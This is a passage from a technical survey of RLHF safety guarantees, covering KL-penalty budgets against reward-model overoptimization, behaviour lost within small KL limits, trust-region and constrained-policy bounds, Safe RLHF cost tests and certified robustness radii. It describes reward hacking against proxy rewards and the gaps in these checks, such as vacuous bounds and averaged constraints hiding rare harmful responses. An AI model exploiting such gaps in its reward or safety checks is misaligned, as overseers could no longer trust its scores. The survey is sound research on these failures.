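where K is the divergence budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term matches the early growth with √KL that Gao and colleagues measured. The M term is new. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further divergence cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to choose better responses.

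The budget grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log(pM) from 6.4 to 12.6, so five hundred times as much data supports about twice the budget and a gain about 40% larger. With p = 1%, the budget would instead go from 1.8 to 8.0 nats. Nobody can look up p for a real model, because it is a stylized quantity, so the formula is a better guide to how the budget should grow than to how large it should be.

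To test the relation, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M explained 99.0%, √M 80.3%, and M 57.1%. These results are strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, but only weak evidence against log M. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M.

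The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not include reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence for the same gain, so a limit of log(pM) could stop it much too early. The theory explains why the gain stops growing but not why it falls. The proxy in the proofs is the average true reward given the data, and optimizing that average cannot lower the expected true reward. The expected true reward can fall only if the reward model makes errors beyond those caused by limited data.

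### Lost behaviour

Performance can also fall when the reward is accurate. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with checkable answers, so training and testing used the same measure of success. Reward on the training problems rose steadily, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a held-out maths contest, rose and then fell. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference policy, with KL penalties of different strengths.

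KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. After 100 further steps, Huang and colleagues measured the divergence in both directions. Stronger penalties sharply reduced KL(π‖π₀), the direction the penalty covers, but KL(π₀‖π) fell much more slowly.

KL(π‖π₀) averages over what the new policy does. It is large if the new policy often does things that the reference policy rarely did, but a behaviour that has disappeared no longer enters the average. If the reference policy shows some behaviour with probability q, training can remove it completely, leaving the proportions of everything else unchanged, with a KL of only −log(1 − q) nats. For example, if the reference policy adds a safety warning to 5% of its answers, removing every warning gives a KL of about 0.05 nats. KL(π₀‖π), which averages over what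 the reference policy does, would be infinite. The harm therefore occurs inside the region that the penalty is meant to keep safe, because the new policy stays well within any ordinary KL limit.

Huang and colleagues tried to preserve old behaviour by adding one correct answer from the reference policy to each group of training answers. They also optimized a mixture of the new and reference policies, which permits larger steps where the reference policy gives an answer high probability. Average accuracy on three maths tests rose from 40.6% to 45.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.6% to 54.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the 7-billion-parameter model gained only 1.7 points and lost one to two points on two general tests.

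They chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which also count towards these averages, so the averages probably overstate the method's benefit a little. The AIME 2025 gains of 2.9 and 6.4 points in the two larger successes are better evidence. When they kept the mixture but left out the added answers, accuracy eventually collapsed again. That supports the explanation that lost behaviour causes the collapse, but the added answers were always correct, and good examples might have helped for other reasons.

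### Errors in the measured penalty

Developers estimate KL divergence by averaging log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over sampled responses y to prompts x. A few responses with extreme ratios can make the estimate unstable, so developers often clip each log-ratio at a threshold τ. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between the objective that developers measure and the one they want. The bound is the sum of a sampling error, a clipping error and an error from reward shift.

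More prompts and responses reduce the sampling error but not the clipping error. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses have a log-ratio of 50. They contribute 0.5 nats to the true divergence, but only 0.1 nats when clipped at τ = 10. The understatement is greatest for the responses furthest from the reference policy. Tang and colleagues recommend setting τ so that the clipped share matches the sampling error. For 10,000 prompts with one response each and 95% confidence, this means clipping about 6% of responses, and a smaller share as the sample grows.

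Reward shift is the mismatch between the responses the reward model learned from and those it now has to score. Its term in the bound is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new prompts and responses from that distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.1, the term is 0.5 when χ² is 24. It reaches 1 when χ² is 99, and the bound then rules nothing out. A change in what users ask can increase χ² even if the policy stays the same. The argument is theoretical, and developers usually can't observe the reward model's error on its training distribution, because preference labels show which response is better, not the true reward of either.

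### Training without the penalty

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty or made it very small. As Huang and colleagues note, DAPO, a prominent algorithm for training reasoning models, has no KL term, and DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of only 0.001. With that coefficient, each nat of divergence subtracts a thousandth of a point of reward from the objective J. A stronger penalty can hold back learning, as the run with a coefficient of 1 showed.

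*RL's Razor* (2025) gives a reason to think developers lose little by this. On-policy training, in which a model learns from its own current outputs, tends to find solutions to a new task that are close to the starting model in KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this tendency and makes the model forget more of its earlier abilities. In the paper's experiments, divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, according to Lambert.

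*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning moved models less than supervised fine-tuning and caused less forgetting. But the correlation between divergence and forgetting across models, methods and datasets was only 0.52 (R² of about 0.27), and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The paper estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so noise may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results. According to *Retaining by Doing*, both papers measured KL(π₀‖π), whereas the usual penalty is on KL(π‖π₀). Even a strong link between KL(π₀‖π) and forgetting would therefore be weak evidence for the usual penalty.

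A tendency to choose nearby solutions doesn't limit how far a model moves, because the nearest policy that solves a task may still be far from the starting model, and developers often keep training after finding it. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The DAPO run that lost accuracy in the ARMOR experiments was also on-policy. *RL's Razor* doesn't test frontier-scale models, and it measures forgetting, which covers only some of the ways a model could become less safe.

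Rewards based on checkable answers can also be faulty, because automatic checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study, notes that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, since the penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct. Without the penalty, nothing limits the distance either, unless the developer adds another constraint. A run stopped early enough may get good scores without the penalty, but the developer then has to measure the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, preferably in both directions, before relying on checks of the starting model.

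Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Huang and colleagues reached higher accuracy with these resets than without them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets gave a better gold reward than either a fixed penalty or one whose coefficient shrank each round. If every round reached its optimum, i rounds with coefficient β would produce the same policy as training with coefficient β/i against the original reference policy. Ten such rounds would therefore weaken the penalty for moving away from the original model as much as cutting the coefficient to a tenth, even though the divergence recorded in each round may look small.

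### Correcting the reward

The most direct fix is to collect new preferences as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate from their curve that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β·d·log k to the gain, where β is one of the curve's fitted constants. At the peak of the original curve, two rounds would raise the gain by 69%. The estimate assumes that distances add up across rounds and that the fitted constants stay the same. They expect it to break down when the rounds are too short.

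Other methods keep the existing reward model but allow for its errors. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the region around the reward model instead of around the policy. They assume that, for each prompt, the errors in the reward model's scores total at most δ across all possible responses. They then seek the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one that could be chosen if the true reward were known.

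The resulting policy spreads its probability over responses with similar scores. If three responses score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and δ is 0.5, the best policy by this standard gives them probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%. Simple maximization would always choose the first. As δ grows, the policy approaches equal probabilities for all three.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a chatbot with half a billion parameters, using a proxy that agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table compares it with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and with a method that guards against the lowest possible reward instead of the greatest regret. None of these methods used a KL penalty, and the figures are averages over five runs, measured where the gold reward peaked.

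| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Guarding against lowest reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Guarding against greatest regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

Guarding against regret raised the peak by 13% over GRPO. Guarding against the lowest reward was too cautious and did worse than no protection. With any of these methods, the gold reward could still fall once the policy had moved too far, so a developer still has to decide when to stop. The table isn't enough to tell whether the new method beats a well-chosen KL penalty. In the best version, δ grows with the KL divergence from the starting model, which makes divergence a measure of how much to distrust the reward model.

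Wang and colleagues used the gold reward model on separate prompts to set δ and tune the method. A real developer would need human judgements for this. The assumed region is also hard to take literally, because a language model has so many possible responses that tiny errors on each would add up to more than any modest δ. The working algorithm rescales δ to the small group of responses it samples, so it only approximates the policy the theory describes.

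Liu and colleagues, whose tighter bound on true reward came up earlier, consider all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy against the worst of them. To choose r, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for the traffic simulator to 0.9 for the insulin controller. Choosing r this way avoids using the hidden true reward, but it doesn't establish that the true reward's correlation with the proxy is r.

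Their policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, and stayed competitive on the true reward. The comparison on true reward is more informative, because the method directly maximizes worst-case return. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, they also scored fixed policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlation levels. The new policies generally had higher average scores and varied less. A variant that treats the true reward as a weighted sum of known features did best when those features were correct, but did worse when the true reward depended on features missing from the proxy.

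The worst-case averages exclude trajectories that went where the reference policy never goes, because the assumed region places no constraint there. Liu and colleagues separately reported how much time each policy spent there. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and insulin simulators, but caution that the network estimating the occupancy ratios may have missed rare ones.

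## When do trust-region and constraint bounds stop telling us anything?

Reinforcement learning changes a model in many updates, and each update learns from responses that an earlier version of the model wrote. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so developers often reuse one batch of responses for several updates. They therefore have to use the earlier version's responses to predict how the updated model will perform. The reference point for this prediction is the version that wrote the latest batch, whereas a KL penalty usually penalizes the model for moving away from one fixed version throughout training.

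### The surrogate objective

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact formula for the performance η of a new policy π′:

η(π′) = η(π) + Σ_s ρ_π′(s) · Σ_a π′(a|s)·A_π(s,a).

For a language model, a state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action a is the next token. The advantage A_π(s,a) is the extra reward expected from taking a in state s instead of letting the old policy π choose, if π makes all the later choices. ρ_π′(s) measures how often the new policy π′ reaches s.

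We can't measure ρ_π′ without running the new policy. The surrogate objective L replaces it with ρ_π, which we can estimate from the old data, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

The surrogate and the true objective have the same value and gradient at the old policy. Both equal η(π) when π′ = π, because a policy has zero average advantage over itself in every state. A small change in the policy affects the true objective by changing how often the model reaches each state and what it does there. The change in how often it reaches a state adds nothing to the gradient, because it is multiplied by the state's average advantage, which is zero at the old policy. The surrogate fully includes the effect of the change in actions, so the gradients match.

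The surrogate becomes inaccurate away from the old policy because the new policy reaches states that the old one rarely reached. Suppose a response has two tokens and causes 100 units of harm if both are bad, and none otherwise. The old policy picks a bad token 1% of the time at each position, and the new policy 11% of the time. Expected harm rises from 0.01 to 1.21, an increase of 1.2. The surrogate predicts an increase of only 0.2, because it is calculated with the old policy's 1% rate of bad first tokens. The missing 1.0 is the harm multiplied by the change in probability at each position (100 × 0.1 × 0.1), so halving both changes would cut the error to a quarter.

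### Bounds on the error

Matching gradients mean that a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true objective, but they don't tell us how small. Kakade and Langford (2002) gave an answer for a new policy that follows the old one with probability 1 − α and some other policy with probability α. In the slightly simplified form that Schulman and colleagues use, it is

η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 2εγα²/(1 − γ)².

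The discount γ makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The term ε is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the other policy's average advantage.

Developers rarely mix policies in this way, so Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any two policies:

η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

Here α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and ε is the largest advantage of any single action. The proof runs the two policies side by side so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement, so an error can arise only if the policies disagree a second time, which is why α is squared.

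With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound allows an error of about 4 when α is 0.01 and about 396 when α is 0.1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so an error bound of 396 does not rule out any possible total.

Developers could use Pinsker's inequality to replace the α² term in the bound with a multiple of the largest KL divergence, then maximize the surrogate minus this penalty at every update. The true objective would never fall, because they could always keep the old policy, which has no penalty. But with γ = 0.99, the penalty coefficient would be 39,600 times ε, and Schulman and colleagues found that the coefficient from the theory makes steps "prohibitively small".

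The practical algorithm, TRPO, departs from the theorem in several ways. It replaces the penalty on divergence with a fixed limit, and it limits the average KL divergence over visited states instead of the maximum over all states. It also ignores errors in the estimated advantages. Simulated robots trained with TRPO and a limit of 0.01 nats learned to swim, hop and walk. With a related method that used a fixed penalty coefficient, the hopper and the walker never learned to move forward.

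Schulman and colleagues could test the maximum-KL version only on their simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the average-KL version. This one test is weak evidence that the average can replace the maximum. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) instead uses the largest divergence in the sampled data, which leaves out unsampled states. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the original bound to justify methods for language models.

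### Limits on cost

Some developers want to cap a cost, such as the number of collisions, while reward rises. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use one surrogate for the reward and another for the cost. Each update maximizes the first, keeps the second below a limit d, and keeps the average KL divergence from the old policy below a step size δ. If the old policy is one of the options, the true cost of the new policy satisfies

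J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)².

ε_C is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up costs over time. The other arises because a change in behaviour at one step alters which states the policy reaches at all later steps.

With a discount of 0.99, a step size of 0.01 and an ε_C of 0.1, the permitted violation is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1/0.0001, or about 140. If an unsafe step counts as 1 and a safe step as 0, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. To reduce the permitted violation to 1, the step size would have to be about 0.0000005, which is about 20,000 times smaller.

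The bound is true, but training can go well even when it is too loose to be informative. Achiam and colleagues used a discount of 0.995 and a step size of 0.01 in their experiments, so the bound permits a violation of about 5,600 times ε_C. In one task, a simulated robot gathered apples on a map with eight bombs and had to keep its average below 0.1 bombs per episode. Even with an ε_C of 0.01, the bound would let the average exceed that limit by 56 bombs per episode. The measured cost followed the limit almost exactly.

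Other methods controlled cost less well. A fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost let a four-legged robot incur enormous costs, and a penalty of 5 kept it from earning any reward. A method that adjusted the penalty during training usually met the cost limit by the end but exceeded it earlier. In one case, the cost stayed within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose too fast for the penalty adjustments to contain it. These comparisons are good evidence for the algorithm, but the numerical bound explains little of its success.

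*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound for constraints that account for the variability of costs as well as their mean. The bound still contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)² and still leaves out the error in estimating advantages and costs from samples.

### A response of 4,096 tokens

Language-model training usually has no discount (γ = 1). The earlier bounds then divide by zero, as Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The response length in tokens, T, plays the role of 1/(1 − γ) instead.

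Li and colleagues take a few steps to derive the bound of 1,677, an earlier example of a vacuous guarantee. Let ε now be the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions across all contexts, and let every reward lie between 0 and 1.

1. In any context, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2ε in size, because no advantage exceeds 1 and the changes in token probabilities add up to at most 2ε.
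2. By token t, the policies have had t − 1 chances to diverge, so the total variation distance between the contexts they reach is at most (t − 1)ε.
3. Moving from the old contexts to the new ones can change the average of any quantity by at most twice its largest size times this distance. The error at token t is therefore at most 4(t − 1)ε².
4. Adding up all T tokens gives 2T(T − 1)ε². By Pinsker's inequality, ε² is at most δ/2, where δ is the largest KL divergence at any token, so the total error is at most T(T − 1)δ.

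For 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, this is 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001, or about 1,677.

Much of the excess comes from step 2. When δ is 0.0001, ε can be as large as 0.0071, so from about the 143rd token the formula gives a bound above 1, although total variation distance cannot exceed 1. Li and colleagues cap the bound at 1 and then find tighter bounds on the shift in contexts. KL divergence adds up along a response, so Pinsker's inequality can be applied once to the accumulated total instead of at every token. At the last token this gives a distance of at most 0.45, compared with 29 from the uncapped formula. Their "mixed" bound uses the divergence of the whole response, which can be far smaller than T times the largest divergence at any one token.

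The table gives the resulting bounds on the error. The mixed bound assumes a KL divergence of 0.01 nats for the whole response. The last column also assumes total variation distances of at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 for the whole response.

| Bound | From KL alone | With total variation as well |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | 839 |
| Classical, capped at 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker on the accumulated KL | 35.0 | 24.7 |
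| Mixed | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The best worst-case bound, 4.1, is about 400 times smaller than the classical one but still exceeds the maximum reward of 1. The abstract calls the resulting guarantees non-vacuous, but they are vacuous at these settings. As δ shrinks, the third bound in the table is the first to reach 1, at a δ of about 0.0000029, once we account for the limit that δ places on the whole-response divergence. If that divergence were held at 0.01, the KL-only mixed bound would reach 1 at a δ of about 0.0000015, but a δ that small would force the divergence down to about 0.006.

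Another bound in the paper uses the average divergence at each position and can be tighter when most tokens barely change. How much tighter depends on measurements from each model.

The table's assumptions also give a simpler bound. If the total variation distance over whole responses is 0.05 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward cannot change by more than 0.05. A developer can therefore rule out a larger drop in average reward from this update, even though none of the bounds in the table can establish an improvement.

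### Average and maximum divergence

The bounds in the first three rows of the table and the mixed bound all need a limit on the largest divergence in any context, but TRPO and many later methods control the average divergence. Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the average guarantees a limit on the maximum, using their earlier example of two policies that differ by 1 nat in a single context. As that context becomes rarer, the average shrinks, but the maximum stays at 1 nat.

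An average can still be useful in a bound. The bound of Achiam and colleagues uses average divergence, although its ε_C term still contains a maximum over states. Qi and colleagues prove a bound for language models that needs no maximum over contexts. The error is at most 4ξ·D, where ξ is the largest possible reward and D is the expected sum of the total variation distances at all tokens. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) defines its trust region by the same sum.

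With a maximum reward of 1, this limit on the error falls below 1 only when D is below 0.25. Over 4,096 tokens, D must then average less than about 0.00006 per token, so this bound is also hard to meet. It covers only average reward, so it doesn't rule out a large change on a rare prompt.

The position of a change also matters, because an early token affects everything after it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error bound weights a change at each token in proportion to the number of tokens still to come. In a 4,096-token response, the first token has 4,095 times the weight of the next-to-last. The paper's method sets stricter limits early in a response and also caps the average divergence so far.

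If that budget is a tenth of the per-token limit, the bound also falls to a tenth, from 1,677 to 168 in the earlier example, but it still grows with T(T − 1). Mao and colleagues report that their method had the best average scores on three years of AIME problems at each model size they tried, so it seems useful even though its guarantee remains vacuous for long responses.

### Masking whole responses

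The policy that writes the responses and the policy in training can differ even before an update. Developers often use one program to generate text quickly and another to train, and these programs round numbers differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks are used. Li and colleagues describe a token whose probability is 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other.

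The proposed remedy, Trust Region Masking, checks every response before the model learns from it. The generating program stores its probabilities for every possible next token, and the training program computes its own probabilities for the same text. The algorithm calculates the exact KL divergence between the two at each token. If the largest value exceeds a threshold δ, it drops the whole response from the update. It still averages over the original number of responses, so a dropped response counts as zero.

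Masking does not bring the two policies closer, whether it drops only the offending tokens or, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, whole responses. The theorem's error bound assumes that the divergence is below δ in every context the old policy can reach, in which case the mask removes nothing. Masking can test this assumption, but if the divergence exceeds δ in any reachable context, the bound does not apply, however many responses the mask removes.

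The recommended share of accepted responses is above 70%. This is a practical warning level that doesn't come from the theorem, since a single rejected response proves the assumption false. The assumption could also be false when every response is accepted, because after 500 responses without a rejection, the true rejection rate could still be about 0.6%.

Li and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee without the assumption. It subtracts the rejection rate, the total variation distance over whole responses, and a bound on the error among accepted responses from the surrogate's predicted gain. If 30% of responses are rejected, the surrogate must predict a gain of more than 0.3, when the maximum reward is 1, for the guarantee to imply any improvement.

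The experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on maths problems and tested on AIME 2025. Ordinary PPO clipping made the mismatch between the two programs worse and lowered the score. Masking stabilized training when the largest token divergence was limited to 0.05 or the average to 0.001. Looser limits of 0.1 on the largest and 0.002 on the average worked only when used together.

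A limit of 0.05 is 500 times the value of δ in the table. Without a separate measurement of the whole-response divergence, the best bound would allow an error of about 2,600 for a 4,096-token response. The average limit worked as well, even though the paper proves that an average cannot control the maximum. So the experiments support masking as a way to stabilize training, at least for this model and task, but they don't test the guarantee.

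Masking also discards long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the algorithm keeps about 90% of 1,000-token responses and 66% of 4,096-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that average over the response to reduce this bias.

### Why PPO clipping does not enforce the trust region

PPO, the most common algorithm of this kind for language models, uses probability ratios instead of a divergence. For each token in a sampled response, it divides the token's new probability by its old one. Once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removes the incentive to move it further out.

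The total variation distance at a token equals half the average of |r − 1| over all the tokens the old policy might have chosen, but PPO uses only the ratio for the sampled token. Qi and colleagues give two examples of how this can mislead. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although only about 0.01 of the probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO does not clip the update, although 0.19 of the probability has moved.

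Clipping also limits the training signal, not the policy itself. Updates from other tokens change the same weights and can still push a clipped token's probability further. PPO doesn't clip when a token has a high ratio and a negative advantage. This normally helps correct a bad action that has become too likely, but Li and colleagues point out that if the high ratio comes from rounding differences, the update will be large and mistaken.

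Qi and colleagues tested how much the trust region matters in practice. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed despite very small learning rates. So did a method that measured change from probabilities the training program had recomputed. Measuring change from the probabilities used to generate the text kept training stable. The reference point therefore has to be the policy that produced the data, including its rounding errors.

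In a search for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse, it was enough to block updates that penalized a token whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent collapse. At most 0.5% of updates exceeded the 0.5 threshold, so a small group of extreme changes seems to have caused the failure.

This threshold is too large for the theorem to give a useful bound. Even if no next-token distribution moved by more than 0.5 in total variation, the classical bound for 4,096 tokens would be about 8.4 million. These runs did not collapse, so a vacuous bound does not predict failure. At such distances, only the experiments distinguish the stable methods from the unstable ones.

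Qi and colleagues' algorithm, DPPO, decides which updates to block by estimating the divergence instead of using the ratio. In their larger tests, which used models with up to 30 billion parameters, it learned faster and more stably than the usual methods. They say computing the full divergence takes too much memory at this scale, so the simplest version compares only the sampled token with all the others combined. The resulting estimate never exceeds the true divergence. A high estimate therefore shows that the policy has moved too far, but the policy may still have left the trust region when the estimate is low.

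### When a model supplies the safety constraint

Nobody has a formula for the harm in a chatbot's answer, the way a robot simulator can count collisions, so Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023) trains a cost model to estimate it. People compare pairs of responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harm. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harm comparisons train the cost model C. The developer then maximizes average reward while keeping the average KL divergence from a reference policy below a limit and the average of C at or below zero, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025).

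The constraint is on the cost model's score, and Safe RLHF gives no guarantee that the trained model satisfies even that. Chittepu and colleagues add a statistical test. They set aside some prompts, train on the rest under a deliberately strict cost limit, and then score the finished model's responses to the unused prompts. From these scores they calculate an upper limit on the average cost:

upper limit = sample mean + t·s/√m.

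Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of prompts, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The algorithm returns the model only if the upper limit is below the permitted cost. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model.

Suppose the permitted cost is zero, the sample mean is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 2. At 95% confidence, 1,000 prompts give an upper limit of about −0.10, so the model passes. With 200 prompts the limit is 0.03, and the model fails. A modest test set can give an informative answer where the trust-region bounds could not. The test uses the new policy's own responses instead of extrapolating from the old policy's, so the model doesn't need to be close to its reference policy.

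The test is valid only if the prompts are independent draws from the population of prompts the model will receive in use, and the sample mean is close to normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues offer a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires fixed limits on the scores instead of a nearly normal sample mean. The stated confidence no longer holds if a developer keeps revising a model and retesting it on the same prompts until it passes.

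A model can also satisfy a constraint on average cost while some of its responses are seriously harmful. If 99% of responses have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is below the limit of zero. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt also don't determine where zero should be, because they reveal only differences in cost. Adding 5 to every score would fit them equally well. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so their user has to choose a cost limit that matches an acceptable level of real harm.

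Several newer methods change the constraint or the training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO, which solves the Safe RLHF problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method balances reward against cost during generation, without changing the model's weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses training that oscillates between reward and safety. It aims to guarantee convergence for the last model of a run, because that is the one developers deploy.

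All of these methods depend on how well the learned cost tracks real harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports both the average learned cost and how often each trained model's responses won a comparison for harmlessness:

| Method | Average learned cost | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | −0.57 | 60.7% |
| RLSF | 1.10 | 54.2% |
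| Safe RLHF | −2.97 | 76.5% |
| The paper's method | −3.03 | 82.1% |

PPO had no cost constraint, but its average cost would satisfy a limit of zero, so that limit is easy to meet here. Safe RLHF and the paper's method have nearly the same learned cost but differ by 5.6 points in win rate. A high-confidence test on the learned cost could pass both models without detecting this difference.

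## What does a certified robustness radius cover?

The bounds and tests discussed so far concern changes to a model, and most average over its inputs. A model whose weights stay the same can still go wrong on a single altered input. For many image classifiers, a change too small for a person to see can switch the label, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A certified radius covers every alteration within it, including those that developers haven't thought to test.

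A certified radius is a distance from a single input, usually the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With values between 0 and 1, an L2 distance of 1 can turn one value from black to white, or change 1,000 values by about 8 steps each on the usual 255-step scale. A certificate applies only to one fixed set of weights, so developers who fine-tune the classifier have to compute it again.

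### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a "smoothed" one that labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Their procedure for certifying an image has four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The label that the original classifier gives most often becomes the candidate.
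2. Label 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count upwards.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound p, at 99.9% confidence, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate label.
4. If p is above ½, return the label with the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 2.33, so the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.16. This formula applies when every other vote is counted for the runner-up. If p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, the general formula is R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

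To prove the simpler formula, Cohen and colleagues consider all classifiers that give the candidate label with probability p and look for the one that would lose the most votes when the image is altered. Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the alteration. After an alteration of size s, this classifier still gives the candidate label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). In the example, the label keeps at least 91% of the votes after an alteration of 0.5, and its share could fall to one half at 1.16.

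No larger radius follows from p alone, because for any larger alteration, some classifier with the same p would change its answer. A particular neural network may still give the same answer under much larger alterations. The radius also depends on the number of copies. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the largest certifiable radius with σ = 0.5 is about 1.91. With 1,000 copies, it is 1.23.

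The table gives results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Radius | Noise σ | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy because it hides more of the picture. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Labelling one without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. The guarantee rules out a switch to another label, but an alteration just inside the radius can leave the vote almost tied, so an attacker may still be able to force an abstention.

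A classifier trained only on clean photographs does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues added noise during training. Some later methods remove the noise before classifying, but the cleaned images still differ a little from real ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trained the classifier for this mismatch and raised the share of images classified correctly and certified at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) made certification almost ten times faster by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the model near the input. The certificate then also has to cover the error in that approximation.

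### Why the per-pixel radius shrinks for large images

Many developers want to know how far every pixel can change at once. If each of d pixel values changes by at most e, the L2 distance is at most e·√d, so an L2 radius of R covers every per-pixel change up to R/√d. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, a radius of 1.16 allows each value to change by about 5/255. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same radius allows only 0.76/255. Image files usually store values in whole steps of 1/255, so for the larger image the certificate doesn't cover even a one-step change to every value, though it does cover one-step changes to any 87,000 of them.

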